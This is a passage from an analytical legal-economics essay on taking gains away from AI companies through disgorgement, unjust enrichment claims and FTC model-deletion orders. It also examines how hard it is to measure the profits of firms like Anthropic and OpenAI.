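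For accidents, the extra charge has to be much larger because it must also make up for the times when nothing goes wrong. *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents* (Cooter and Porat, 2015) proposes dividing the money saved by the probability that the defendant will have to pay. *The Best Welfare Point* (Sher, 2017) describes Cooter and Porat's example of a doctor who saves $20 by skipping a precaution and causes a patient $1,000 of harm. If the doctor had a 10% chance of being held liable, the award would be $200. In the running example, the award would have to be at least $40 million, which is the $4 million saving divided by 10%, to keep the company from skipping the safeguard.

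Cooter and Porat see this as the smallest liability that gives injurers the right incentive to take care. It is normally less than the victim's loss, so injurers tend to be more active than under full compensation, while victims, who bear more of the risk, tend to be less active. Sher reports that Cooter and Porat would use it where the overall effect on behaviour is better and courts can measure the saving more easily than the loss. It would leave the AI company's victims $20 million short, so it makes most sense for someone who cares more about preventing accidents than about compensating victims.

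The difficulty is that the court must know the probability of an accident. If it thought the chance was 12%, it would award about $33 million. The company's expected bill would then be $3.3 million, and it would save money by skipping the safeguard. Full damages leave more room for error because a $60 million award could fall by a third before the company stopped buying the safeguard. AI companies also release new kinds of systems that have no accident record for estimating the probability. In the same trial, the company would want the risk to look small when the court decides whether it was negligent and large when the court calculates the award.

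Levmore and Stuntz make a similar complaint about multipliers in general. The multiplier must be 1.33 if a defendant's carelessness hurts someone 75% of the time and 2 if it hurts someone half the time, so courts may need a separate figure for every industry or even every company. Multipliers can also make it profitable to be a victim. If skipping a $50 precaution causes only $60 of harm, a multiplier of 1.33 would give the victims about $67. Levmore and Stuntz worry that an employee might even arrange an accident with a friend who then claims the money. A court could prevent this by holding back part of the award, but that would add administrative costs. They note that no legal system relies on making wrongdoers give up their gains to control this kind of wrong.

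### Combining gain and harm

Courts could also use both measures. Huang (2016), in *The Equipoise Effect*, starts from the fact that giving up the whole gain leaves a person indifferent between acting and not acting, so that person will respond to any other consideration, however small. If courts take the gain in some cases and award ordinary damages in the rest, the damages decide what people do.

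The arithmetic is simple when the harm is certain. Suppose that courts use each measure half the time and that nobody knows in advance which it will be. The person's expected result is

½ × (*g* − *g*) + ½ × (*g* − *h*) = ½ × (*g* − *h*)

This is positive when the gain exceeds the harm and negative when it doesn't, just as under pure harm-based liability. The mixture therefore deters harmful acts without deterring useful ones, even under strict liability. Small mistakes have little effect on this result. Someone who gains $1,000 by causing $2,000 of harm expects to lose $500, and undervaluing the gain by $50 in half the cases would reduce that loss by only $25. Huang thinks the approach could be useful where harm is hard to measure, although its accuracy depends on ideal conditions.

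Accidents don't meet those conditions unless the gain-based half of the mixture includes a multiplier. If the AI company paid $4 million after half its accidents and $60 million after the other half, its expected bill without the safeguard would be $3.2 million, and it would skip the safeguard. Replacing the $4 million with Cooter and Porat's $40 million would raise the expected bill to $5 million, and the company would buy the safeguard.

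Sher would combine the two measures in every award. The victim would receive full damages plus half of any extra profit left after paying them. In one of Sher's examples, a manufacturer makes an additional $1,000 but fails to install safety equipment, and a worker suffers a $600 loss. The manufacturer pays $800, which is halfway between the loss and the gain. A company with no extra profit left after damages would still pay the damages in full.

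Sher's formula gives $80 million in the running example. Under strict liability, the company would be willing to spend up to $6.4 million on a safeguard that prevents $4.8 million of harm. Sher thinks awards above the victim's loss are justified because companies are overconfident about risks and because people with small injuries seldom sue. Both are reasons to charge more than the loss, but a company's profit bears little relation to how overconfident it is or how many of its victims don't sue, so a multiplier based on those two problems would address them better.

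### When courts undervalue the harm

Harm-based liability looks good in Polinsky and Shavell's model partly because they assume that courts overvalue harm as often as they undervalue it. But Kaplan (2023), in *The Other View of the Cathedral*, argues that judges and jurors have implicit biases that lead them to undervalue the rights of racial minorities, who therefore get too little protection whenever a court sets the price of violating their rights.

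Kaplan's argument is about the difference between liability rules and property rules. According to Jotwell's review of the article, someone can infringe a right protected by a liability rule if they pay what a court decides it is worth, but can acquire a right protected by a property rule only through a voluntary transaction. Under a property rule, the owner can refuse an offer that is too low, and a jury's biases matter less.

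A court can calculate a company's profit without valuing the victim's injury, but this advantage of gain-based awards disappears if there is a fault requirement. Suppose jurors in the running example value the victims' $60 million loss at only $45 million. Under the Hand formula, the safeguard then appears to prevent only $3.6 million of expected harm at a cost of $4 million, so the jurors find that the company wasn't negligent, and it owes nothing under either measure. Taking the profit after every accident would avoid this problem, but it would bring back the mismatch between profit and harm. Property rules aren't available either, because an AI company can't negotiate in advance with every stranger its product might injure.

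In articles published in 1984 and 1985, Donald Wittman had already connected the choice of measure to who should make the decision. According to Polinsky and Shavell, he was interested in whether the injurer or the victim should decide how much care the injurer takes. The central point of the 1985 article, as Wonnell reports it, is that a person who must give up the whole gain has no reason to care about either the gain or the harm. Under harm-based liability, the injurer keeps the gain and pays for the harm, and so has a reason to compare them. Gain-based liability leaves any such reason with the victim, who receives the gain and suffers the harm. That is useful if the victim can permit or refuse the activity, but a person hit by a delivery robot never had the chance to do either.

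### Deliberate takings

People who use someone's property without permission are in a different position, because they could usually have asked. Wonnell argues that this is the one case where taking away the gain is clearly appropriate. If the user values the property more than its owner does, they can agree on a price, so society loses nothing by deterring every unauthorised use. Polinsky and Shavell's objection to gain-based strict liability, that it deters useful acts as well as harmful ones, has little force when the useful acts can still happen with permission.

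Small mistakes by the court also matter less when a company could have bought a licence. With a $2 million licence, the company that used the photo archive would have kept $3 million of the $5 million profit from the photographs. Without one, it has to give up the $5 million if the owner sues. If the court undervalued the profit by $50,000, the company would keep only $50,000, and infringement would become the better choice only if the court undervalued the profit by more than $3 million. An AI company that skips a safeguard has no licence to buy instead, because nobody offers one for endangering the public.

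The company might still escape detection. If it had only a 30% chance of paying, it could expect to keep $3.5 million without a licence, more than it would keep with one. To remove that advantage, the chance of paying must be at least 40%, or the award must exceed the profit. Wonnell also doesn't see why the law should aim to leave a deliberate wrongdoer indifferent. When conduct is clearly wrong and easy to avoid, punitive damages or criminal penalties can make it thoroughly unattractive.

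Levmore and Stuntz add an example from criminal procedure. When American police find evidence through an illegal search, courts usually exclude it from the suspect's trial, so the government loses what it gained. If courts awarded damages instead, they would struggle to set the amount, because the main harms are humiliation and lost privacy. Damages could also make police too cautious, since an officer receives no personal reward for an additional lawful search but would risk paying for one that a court later found unlawful. Excluding the evidence avoids putting a price on the harm and leaves the officer no worse off than if the search had never happened.

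### What people do in experiments

These models describe people who respond only to money, and real people may behave differently. No published experiment appears to compare harm-based and gain-based awards directly. The closest is *Laws and Norms*, an experiment from the Canadian research centre CIRANO, in which participants chose between actions that earned them money but could impose losses on strangers. Some played without any liability, some under strict liability for the harm, and some under a negligence rule that required payment only when an action caused more harm than benefit. Enforcement was either perfect or so weak that liability gave participants too little financial reason to hold back.

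Liability made people more considerate of others, and strict liability seemed to have a larger effect than negligence. The researchers were studying how legal duties interact with social norms, and such an interaction would matter for the simulation. If people dislike breaking the law, many won't cause $100 of harm for the one dollar that a court overlooks. The effect would have to be much stronger to make the accident rule work in the running example, where skipping the safeguard saves the company an expected $3.6 million. The participants were also individuals making their own choices, whereas managers who answer to shareholders decide what a company spends on safety.

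### Whether companies would look for risks

The calculations so far assume that the company knows its risks. With new AI systems, it often has to discover them, and liability can discourage it from trying. Ramakrishnan explains that a company that tests its product and finds a danger may be able to cite the testing as proof of care, but it has also created evidence that the product can cause the injury and that the company knew. That knowledge can lead to punitive damages. Bad publicity also discourages testing, but regulators can require makers of products such as cars and chemicals to test them and disclose the results. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI because it has no comparable regime.

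Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, but evidence of it could still increase what a jury awards. Evidence about causation would become more damaging, because it would be enough to establish liability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it. If a criminal uses a published model for a cyberattack, victims will find it harder to prove which model was involved than if the developer had kept the model on its own servers and logged its use. The need to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, the developer would at least have to worry that a jury will consider publishing the weights careless.

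Ramakrishnan is writing about compensation, but the same reasoning applies to gain-based awards, though how strongly depends on how those awards work. Under the Restatement, the company in the photo archive example owes $5 million instead of $2 million if it acted knowingly. It also owes the higher amount if it ignored a known risk, so a company can't safely disregard its lawyers' warnings, though it may still prefer not to ask for their advice.

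Taking the whole profit after any accident, regardless of fault, would remove that reason for ignorance, because the company's knowledge wouldn't affect the payment. But it would create a strong reason to hide small accidents. An incident that costs one customer $10,000 leads to a claim for about $10,000 under harm-based liability, but could cost the AI company $100 million under the whole-profit rule. Developers and regulators learn a lot from minor incidents, which this rule would make as expensive to admit as major ones.

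Ramakrishnan instead suggests penalizing failures to investigate. Legislatures could make a developer that wrongfully harms someone pay extra damages if it then fails to discover and disclose the incident, or if it had not hired independent evaluators to look for that kind of risk. Directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if no independent evaluator had examined the risks. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough and wants regulators to require investigation before anything goes wrong.

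Gain-based penalties would be more useful in that setting, because a regulator can check whether a company has run a required test or installed a safeguard without waiting for an accident. Polinsky and Shavell cite an American environmental law that requires penalties to be at least as large as the economic value of delaying compliance. They warn that a regulator who underestimates the cost of compliance could still permit great harm, so the penalty should exceed the estimated cost by some margin. If inspectors were certain to notice that the AI company lacked its $4 million safeguard, an annual penalty slightly above $4 million would be enough. If they caught half of all violations, it would have to be slightly above $8 million. The regulator would still need a multiplier, but could base it on its own inspection rate rather than on the unknown chance of an AI accident.

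## Enrichment claims and model deletion in AI cases

Some scholars argue that courts could take gains from AI companies without a new statute, because victims can already sue for unjust enrichment. The US government has also ordered companies to delete AI models built with data they had no right to use. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", although the company doesn't hand anything over.

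### An argument about deepfakes

Deepfakes are realistic fake images, videos or recordings made with AI. Their victims include girls whose faces appear in fake sexual images and a British executive who sent fraudsters $243,000 after a call that seemed to come from his boss. Victims often can't find out who made a deepfake, and a federal statute largely shields the platforms that host it. Gordon-Tapiero (2025), in *Unreal and Unjust*, therefore proposes suing the companies that make the tools. The argument has four premises:

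1. Companies gain from tools that produce deepfakes.
2. Some of the gain comes at the expense of the people harmed, because the power to harm others attracts some users.
3. The gain is unjust, because the companies could have made their tools safer and chose not to.
4. Anyone who is unjustly enriched at another's expense must give up the benefit.

If courts accepted all four, unsafe tools would become less profitable. Companies would then have a reason to add safeguards, such as watermarks that identify AI-made content or user registration that makes abusers traceable.

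Gordon-Tapiero describes four ways a company gains from an image or video generator. A good generator raises the company's value, and investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025. The company saves money by not developing safeguards. It collects users' prompts and uploaded pictures, which can help it train later models. It also sells subscriptions, which may include faster service, longer videos or the removal of watermarks.

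Gordon-Tapiero sees three advantages of an unjust enrichment claim over a tort claim. Victims could sue the developer without working out how much of the harm came from the deepfake's creator, the people who shared it and the platform that hosted it. More people could sue, including organisations that represent victims and state attorneys general, who brought unjust enrichment claims against tobacco companies and, in Nevada's case, against YouTube in 2025. Courts could also count a company's profits more easily than they could value humiliation or lost trust in elections. Gordon-Tapiero accepts that ordinary damages may work better in some cases, and the executive's $243,000 loss is easy to count.

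### The climate argument behind it

Much of this reasoning comes from *Climate Change as Unjust Enrichment* (Gilboa, Kaplan and Sarel, 2024). Tort claims over climate change usually fail because the harm is spread over billions of people, lies largely in the future and has many causes. The profits, however, exist now and belong to identifiable companies.

Gilboa and colleagues propose two kinds of claim. One requires that the company broke environmental rules, was grossly careless or hid the damage it was doing. The other requires no wrongdoing, but applies only if the company accounts for a significant share of the world's emissions, earns high profits from the activity and doesn't share the gains equally with the whole population. They reason that a stable climate belongs to everyone, including future generations, and that a few companies are using up more than their share. Consumers and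 small firms would never be liable.

Gilboa and colleagues use *Riggs v. Palmer* (New York, 1889) to explain who could sue. Elmer Palmer poisoned his grandfather to stop him from changing his will. The court gave Palmer's inheritance to two aunts, although nobody could prove they would have received it without the murder. Gilboa and colleagues think courts could similarly let young people, local governments or environmental groups claim a polluter's profits without proving a specific loss.

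Courts have barely tested the theory. The leading case began in 2018, when the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor and ExxonMobil. Colorado Judicial Branch's *Order re Defendants Motions to Dismiss* (2024) lists unjust enrichment as one of six claims, but the local governments mainly want compensation for their costs. According to the Colorado Supreme Court's opinion, which Suncor (2025) attached to its appeal, Boulder alleges the companies kept profiting from fossil fuels after they knew about the harm.

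According to the Climate Litigation Database, the trial judge let the enrichment claim continue in 2024 only because the companies' motion had no separate section arguing against it. The judge therefore did not decide whether the theory is sound. In May 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court held that federal law didn't block Boulder's claims, and the companies appealed.

The US Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October 2026. The justices will consider whether federal law rules out state-law claims over global emissions, and whether they have jurisdiction to decide that now (Climate Litigation Database, *Suncor Energy (U.S.A.) Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County*). *U.S. Supreme Court weighs local governments’ climate change lawsuits* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the justices as grappling with whether local governments can sue at all. The decision could determine the fate of more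 than two dozen similar claims, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). Even if Boulder wins, Colorado courts will still have to decide whether selling fossil fuels can amount to unjust enrichment.

### Does the company gain at the victim's expense?

Gilboa and colleagues explain that a gain can come at someone's expense in two ways. The claimant may have lost what the defendant gained, as with a mistaken payment. Or the defendant may have gained by violating the claimant's rights, as with the borrowed egg-washing machine, whose owner lost nothing.

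Neither description fits most victims of deepfake fraud. Gordon-Tapiero mentions a retired grandmother in New Zealand who lost $224,000 after a fake video of the prime minister persuaded her to invest in a cryptocurrency. The money went to the fraudsters, and the company that made the video tool gained at most a subscription fee from them.

People whose faces or voices appear in a deepfake have a better argument. Many American states let people control the commercial use of their likeness, which makes it resemble property. But the user chose the victim and created the deepfake, while the developer supplied a tool with many harmless uses. For a claim against the developer to succeed, a court would have to find that supplying the tool violated the victim's rights, and tort law already deals with that sort of question.

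The argument is strongest against an app designed to turn ordinary photos of people into fake nudes. Its maker sells the violation itself, much like the hired thug whose fee Weinrib would give to the victim. Gordley's objection that a person's safety from violence isn't something the thug can sell has less force here, because celebrities and models do sell the use of their likeness.

Voters who lose trust in elections have the weakest claim. Gordon-Tapiero counts society as a victim and would let attorneys general sue on its behalf. Harm to society may be a good reason to fine the company, but it doesn't show that the company profited from a right belonging to the state.

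Having an obvious defendant is also less of an advantage than it seems, because a victim can sue the same developer for negligence or a defective product. If several companies offer similar tools, a victim who sues for unjust enrichment must still show which of them profited from the deepfake. That is hard without a watermark or a record of who used the tool, and Gordon-Tapiero complains that companies often provide neither.

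### Is the gain unjust if nobody was at fault?

Gordon-Tapiero points out that the recipient of a mistaken payment owes restitution without having done anything wrong. Similarly, a patient who receives emergency treatment while unconscious owes the doctor a fair price. In both examples, though, the claimant provided the benefit. The deepfake victim hasn't given the company money or done any work for it.

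Gordon-Tapiero relies on fault to explain why the gain is unjust, arguing that companies make "dangerous design choices", leave out safeguards and put profits before people's wellbeing. To assess this, a court would need something like the Hand formula, which requires an estimate of the harm, and the enrichment claim was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary. If the carelessness hasn't yet hurt the claimant, the reasoning in *Babstock* would also be an obstacle to the claim.

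The version of the climate argument that allows liability without wrongdoing doesn't apply well to AI either. Public trust in recordings may be a shared resource, and deepfakes may be using it up. But the three conditions that Gilboa and colleagues set would make only the largest and most profitable companies liable. That might include OpenAI and Google, but it would exclude a small company that sells only fake nudes. The conditions make more sense for emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever releases it, whereas AI companies of the same size can differ enormously in how much harm they cause.

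### Are the gains easy to count?

Profits are already in dollars, but a court still has to decide which profits to count. The four gains that Gordon-Tapiero lists overlap. Investors value a company by the profits they expect, including those from future subscriptions and from having more data. Adding the company's value to its subscription revenue would therefore count some of the same money twice.

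Even a company's value can be hard to determine. Gordon-Tapiero values Google's DeepMind at $67.05 billion, but the footnote cites the share page of DeepMind Platform, a different company listed in South Korea. Google's DeepMind has no publicly traded shares, so a court would have to estimate its value from Google's accounts.

Apportioning the defendant's gain is harder. Gilboa and colleagues discuss a lawsuit that Indigenous groups from the Amazon brought against the French supermarket chain Casino over beef linked to illegal deforestation. The groups sought $3.7 million, while Casino's revenue in Latin America was $15 billion in 2020. Gilboa and colleagues suggest that even a small fraction of that revenue would deter Casino better than the damages. But the court would need to know Casino's profit on the beef in question, and the $15 billion is revenue, most of it from other groceries.

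Suppose an image generator earns $100 million a year from subscriptions, and 1% of that comes from people who use it to make abusive deepfakes. The gain from abuse is then about $1 million, or $50 for each victim if there are 20,000. The company wouldn't spend $4 million on watermarks and registration to avoid paying that $1 million, even if it were certain to lose in court every year. An app that makes only fake nudes would face a serious threat because it would have to give up everything it earned, and a court could easily work out how much came from abuse.

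How the court defines the gain matters just as much. In an example from Gilboa and colleagues, a firm can choose high or low emissions. With high emissions it spends 1 and earns 4, for a profit of 3, and causes harm of 10. With low emissions it spends 2 and earns 3, for a profit of 1, and causes no harm. They suggest three measures that a court could use if the firm chooses high emissions:

| What the firm gives up | Payment | Profit it keeps |
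|---|---|---|
| The extra profit from high emissions | 2 | 1 |
| Its whole profit | 3 | 0 |
| The cost it saved by not running cleanly | 1 | 2 |

Only taking the whole profit makes high emissions clearly worse for the firm than low emissions. If the firm loses just the extra profit, it keeps 1 either way, though Gilboa and colleagues expect legal costs and bad publicity to make low emissions the better choice. If it loses just the saved cost, it keeps 2 with high emissions and earns 1 with low emissions, so this measure deters too little here. Gilboa and colleagues offer it for cases where the other two would deter too much.

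The saved cost understates the gain because high emissions also increase sales. The same could be true of deepfakes. A company that removes its filters saves the cost of running them and may also attract customers who want an unfiltered tool. If a court made the company pay only what it saved on filters, the company would keep the profit from those customers.

Gain-based liability suits deepfakes better than rare accidents in one respect, because a popular image generator with no safeguards will produce harmful deepfakes every year. If attorneys general sued every year and always won, and the company's only gain from leaving out safeguards was the cost it saved, a payment slightly above that cost would be enough to deter it, as with the regulatory penalties discussed earlier.

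### When the company has taken something

Claims over training data avoid several of these problems, because the company has used something the claimants created. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* that copyright law offers only two outcomes, both bad. If training on copyrighted work is infringement, creators can stop it and claim damages large enough to destroy the industry. If it is fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, creators receive nothing and have less reason to produce new work. Models would then have to train more on other models' output, which could make them worse.

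Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan propose that AI companies pay creators roughly the market value of their contribution, but creators couldn't refuse to let a company use their work. In the photo archive example, the company would owe the $2 million licence fee, which is also what Weinrib would award. Because the payment is based on market value rather than the company's profits, a company that earned nothing from the photographs would owe the same amount.

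Remedies can fall between ruining an AI company and taking nothing from it. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use but that its collection of pirated copies was not protected. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to delete its models. Copyright law produced a large payment without ending the business, although the payment was for the pirated copies and not for the training.

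In the United States, unjust enrichment claims over training also face preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims protecting essentially the same rights. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan try to avoid it by focusing on the training itself, which they distinguish from copying works into a dataset and from producing outputs that resemble them. In January 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed an unjust enrichment claim by programmers over GitHub's AI coding assistant, holding that copyright law preempted it. The next month another judge dismissed a similar claim by the comedian Sarah Silverman and other writers against OpenAI, because they hadn't alleged that OpenAI obtained a benefit from them through mistake, fraud, coercion or request.

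Companies that control access to data may have better prospects. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for breach of contract and unjust enrichment, among other claims, alleging that Anthropic's software had collected posts from its website without permission. Reddit sells AI companies access to its data, and Google reportedly agreed to pay about $60 million a year for it. A court would therefore have a market price to start from, whereas there is none for exposing people to a dangerous model.

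Plaintiffs have also made enrichment claims over injuries. The mother in *Garcia* included one in her case against Character.AI and Google, but the case settled, so no court will decide what gain, if any, the companies owed her. The distinction between taking something and creating a risk would have mattered. Her son had given the app his conversations, which are useful for improving a chatbot. A court could estimate the value of that data, but it would be unrelated to the harm of his death.

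Payments for data also do little to improve safety. A company can skip safeguards whether it licensed its training photographs or stole them. If companies owe the market value of the photographs they used, installing safeguards doesn't reduce what they owe.

### Ordering companies to delete models

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, has used a harsher remedy for wrongly obtained data, ordering the deletion of algorithms derived from it. Its best-known early case involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that collected Facebook data through a personality quiz app. The app falsely told users that it wouldn't collect their names or other identifying information. In 2019 the FTC ordered the consultancy to delete the data and any algorithms it had derived from them. The order had little effect on the company, which had already filed for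 bankruptcy.

Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on, but it was on by default for most of them. The company also used some of their photos to develop its face recognition technology. Under a 2021 settlement, it had to delete the resulting models but paid no fine. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission.

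FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter defended model deletion in 2021, arguing that companies shouldn't profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms built with it. If a company had to delete only the data, it would keep the algorithm, which is most of what it wanted. Model deletion became more useful to the FTC that year, when the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency couldn't use one of its main legal powers to recover money for consumers.

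In December 2023 the FTC applied deletion to a different kind of wrong, an alleged failure to take reasonable precautions. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and its staff had followed or accused innocent customers after false matches. The FTC said that Rite Aid had failed to take steps such as testing the system's accuracy. The settlement required the company to stop using face recognition for security for five years and to delete the images it had collected and algorithms developed from them.

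The Trump administration has been more sceptical of orders that restrict AI. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for reviewing existing FTC orders and changing any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake product reviews. The order had banned a service and didn't require the deletion of a model. Because the complaint was that customers could misuse the tool, the withdrawal suggests that the agency is now less willing to restrict AI products over what users might do with them. The reasoning against Everalbum doesn't depend on misuse by customers, because the company itself had misled its users.

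Private plaintiffs have asked for deletion too. The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, wants the court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles.

### A penalty unrelated to the gain

The law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* that deletion can be grossly disproportionate. A company may have to destroy a model because some of its training data were illicit, even if those data contributed almost nothing to it. Disgorgement of money is normally limited to the profit attributable to the wrong, but deleting a model also destroys the value that came from lawful data, computing power and the engineers' work.

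In the photo archive example, the licence would have cost $2 million and the photographs bring in $5 million a year. If training a replacement model cost $50 million, deletion would cost the company ten times its yearly gain from the photographs, plus any sales lost while it had no model. Deletion would cost the same even if the archive had supplied only one photograph in a million.

Deletion can also be too lenient. A company that has already earned $5 million from the photographs keeps the money when it deletes the model. If it was about to replace the model anyway, a real possibility in an industry that releases new models every few months, it loses almost nothing. Courts could require the company to delete later models derived from the first, but this would make the disproportion worse, since the illicit data would usually account for even less of those models' value.

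Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy because it can deter companies that would treat a fine as a business expense, and it can stop a model from causing further harm. He would have courts apply the considerations that traditionally limit court orders of this kind: how much the defendant knew, how blameworthy it was, the hardship to each side, and whether a more tailored remedy would work. Everalbum would still be a good candidate because it misled the people whose photographs it used, but a company that unknowingly bought a few stolen pictures from an apparently honest seller would not.

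Christina Lee's *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* criticizes model deletion more broadly. Lee distinguishes cases where a company built a model with illicit data from cases where someone used a model harmfully. Deletion in the first kind of case follows the idea that wrongdoers shouldn't keep their gains, while in the second it is more like recalling a dangerous product. Lee thinks it often serves neither purpose well. Several companies may help to build, adapt and sell an AI system, so deleting a model can hurt businesses that did nothing wrong while barely affecting the one that did. Lee wants courts and regulators to choose from a wider range of remedies according to the harm. In the Rite Aid case, for example, accuracy tests and a ban on unreliable matches would address the false accusations more directly than deleting algorithms.

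### Deletion as a punishment for carelessness

If a court could order a model deleted because its developer had been careless, the strength of the deterrent would depend on how much the model cost to replace. The AI company in the running example faces a 10% yearly chance of an accident if it skips its $4 million safeguard. Suppose that deletion is the only penalty and applies only if the company was careless. The company would buy the safeguard if losing the model would cost it more than $40 million, because a 10% chance of losing $40 million is an expected loss of $4 million.

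A leading developer would easily pass this threshold. A small company that had adapted someone else's model for $200,000 would expect to lose only $20,000 a year and would skip the safeguard. Yet both might expose the public to the same $60 million accident. Deletion would therefore put the most pressure on companies with expensive models, whether or not those models were the most dangerous.

Deleting the model would also do nothing for the victims, and it could leave them with less. If the small company couldn't pay the $60 million, the model might be one of its few remaining assets. If the model was safe to use, a court could order the company to sell it and give the proceeds to the victims.

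Deletion makes more sense as a way to prevent future accidents. If a model is dangerous and nobody can repair it, a court or regulator has good reason to take it out of use, however little the company gained from it. If a $4 million safeguard would solve the problem, an order to install it would protect the public at far lower cost. And if the developer has published the model's weights, deleting its own copy won't remove the copies other people have downloaded.

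## Measuring gains that are spread widely

A court that takes away a company's gain has to measure that gain. The latest accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this is harder than Gordon-Tapiero expects. Each company took in at least $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss.

### Companies without a profit

Anthropic disclosed its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). An order to give up the quarter's operating profit would therefore have cost the company $974 million for a wrong committed in June and nothing for the same wrong in July. Revenue rose by 47%, so customers hadn't lost interest. The company blamed the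 loss mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

The answer also depends on which costs are counted. Anthropic made a profit of about $2.5 billion, or 15% of revenue, before stock-based pay and the donation charges, but lost $23.3 billion once every cost was included. Most of that loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The notes become more valuable when the company does, and accountants record the increase as a loss for the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) reports that changes in the value of financing instruments also made up $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss in the first half of the year.

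OpenAI is privately held, so its figures come from leaks. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That loss excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss reported in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

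| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | About $2.5 billion profit | $10.9 billion loss |
| Operating result | $0.6 billion loss | $13.5 billion loss |
| Net result | $23.3 billion loss | Not public |

A company that loses money can still gain from a wrong. If OpenAI skipped a $4 million safeguard, it would lose $4 million less, the same kind of gain as the wages saved in the egg-washing case. It could also afford to pay. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a person familiar with its finances cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026), although it expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year. But a rule that takes a company's overall profit would collect nothing from OpenAI for as long as it spent more than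 it earned.

### Company value

Investors can grow rich from a company that makes losses, so the rise in a company's value can show gains that its profits don't. For Anthropic, though, the size of that rise would depend heavily on the date. On 17 November, Anthropic estimated that its shares would sell for between $70 and $78 (Anthropic, 2026, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*). They sold for $83. On 19 November they opened at $111.50 (Terrats, 2026, *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*) and closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 26 November they had fallen below the offer price, and on 4 December they stood 45% above it.

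Landymore puts the company's value in the share sale at $1.5 trillion, so a 45% rise is about $675 billion. A court that measured the gain from the offer price would have found no gain at Thanksgiving and $675 billion the following week, and nothing the company did to its products in between would explain the difference. Companies that haven't gone public pose the opposite problem, because outsiders learn their value only when they raise money. OpenAI has already lowered the valuation it is seeking in its current funding round, according to Forlini.

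The rise also belongs to shareholders. Anthropic received $83 for each new share it sold in the offering, whatever happened to the price later. Early investors made most of the gain, and Terrats reports that a handful of venture capital firms hold stakes worth more than ten times what they paid. If a court charged Anthropic for the increase, the cost would fall on whoever owned the shares at the time of the judgment, including people who bought at $111.50, long after most of the gain had gone to others.

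### Tracing a profit to one feature

Even when a company's profit is clear, apportioning it is especially hard for a general-purpose model, because customers use the same model for thousands of tasks.

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging for tokens, the small units of data that a model processes (MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026). A token bill shows how much work the model did but not what it was for, such as drafting a contract or a phishing email. The developer might find this out from its logs. That is harder when the customer is another software company serving its own users, and Terrats reports that Anthropic gets nearly a quarter of its revenue from two clients.

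Gains from subscriptions are even harder to measure. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot and spends 1% of their time on it making abusive images. If we divide the fee by time spent, the developer earned 20 cents a month from the abuse. But if the person would have cancelled without the image tool, the developer earned the whole $20 from it.

Then there is the cost of training, which all the features share. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion to train a model, earns $1.5 billion from it and spends $300 million running it, for a profit of $200 million. One feature, a romantic chatbot that harms some teenagers, brings in $60 million and costs $15 million to run. There are two obvious ways to calculate the profit from the chatbot:

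| Treatment of the training cost | Calculation | Profit from the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it, because the company would have trained the model anyway | $60 million − $15 million | $45 million |
| Deduct a share in proportion to revenue (4%) | $60 million − $15 million − $40 million | $5 million |

The $45 million figure is better for deterrence because the company would have lost that much by leaving the chatbot out. But applying the same method to every feature gives a total of $1.2 billion, six times the company's profit. If several groups of victims sued over different features, the company could owe far more than it made.

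Training data cause a similar difficulty. Wilf-Townsend worries about deleting models to which the unlawful data contributed almost nothing, but a causal test can also credit data with too much of the profit. Suppose a coding assistant earns $10 million if its developer trains it on both textbooks and sample programs, and nothing if either is missing. Removing either would eliminate the $10 million, so each seems responsible for the entire profit.

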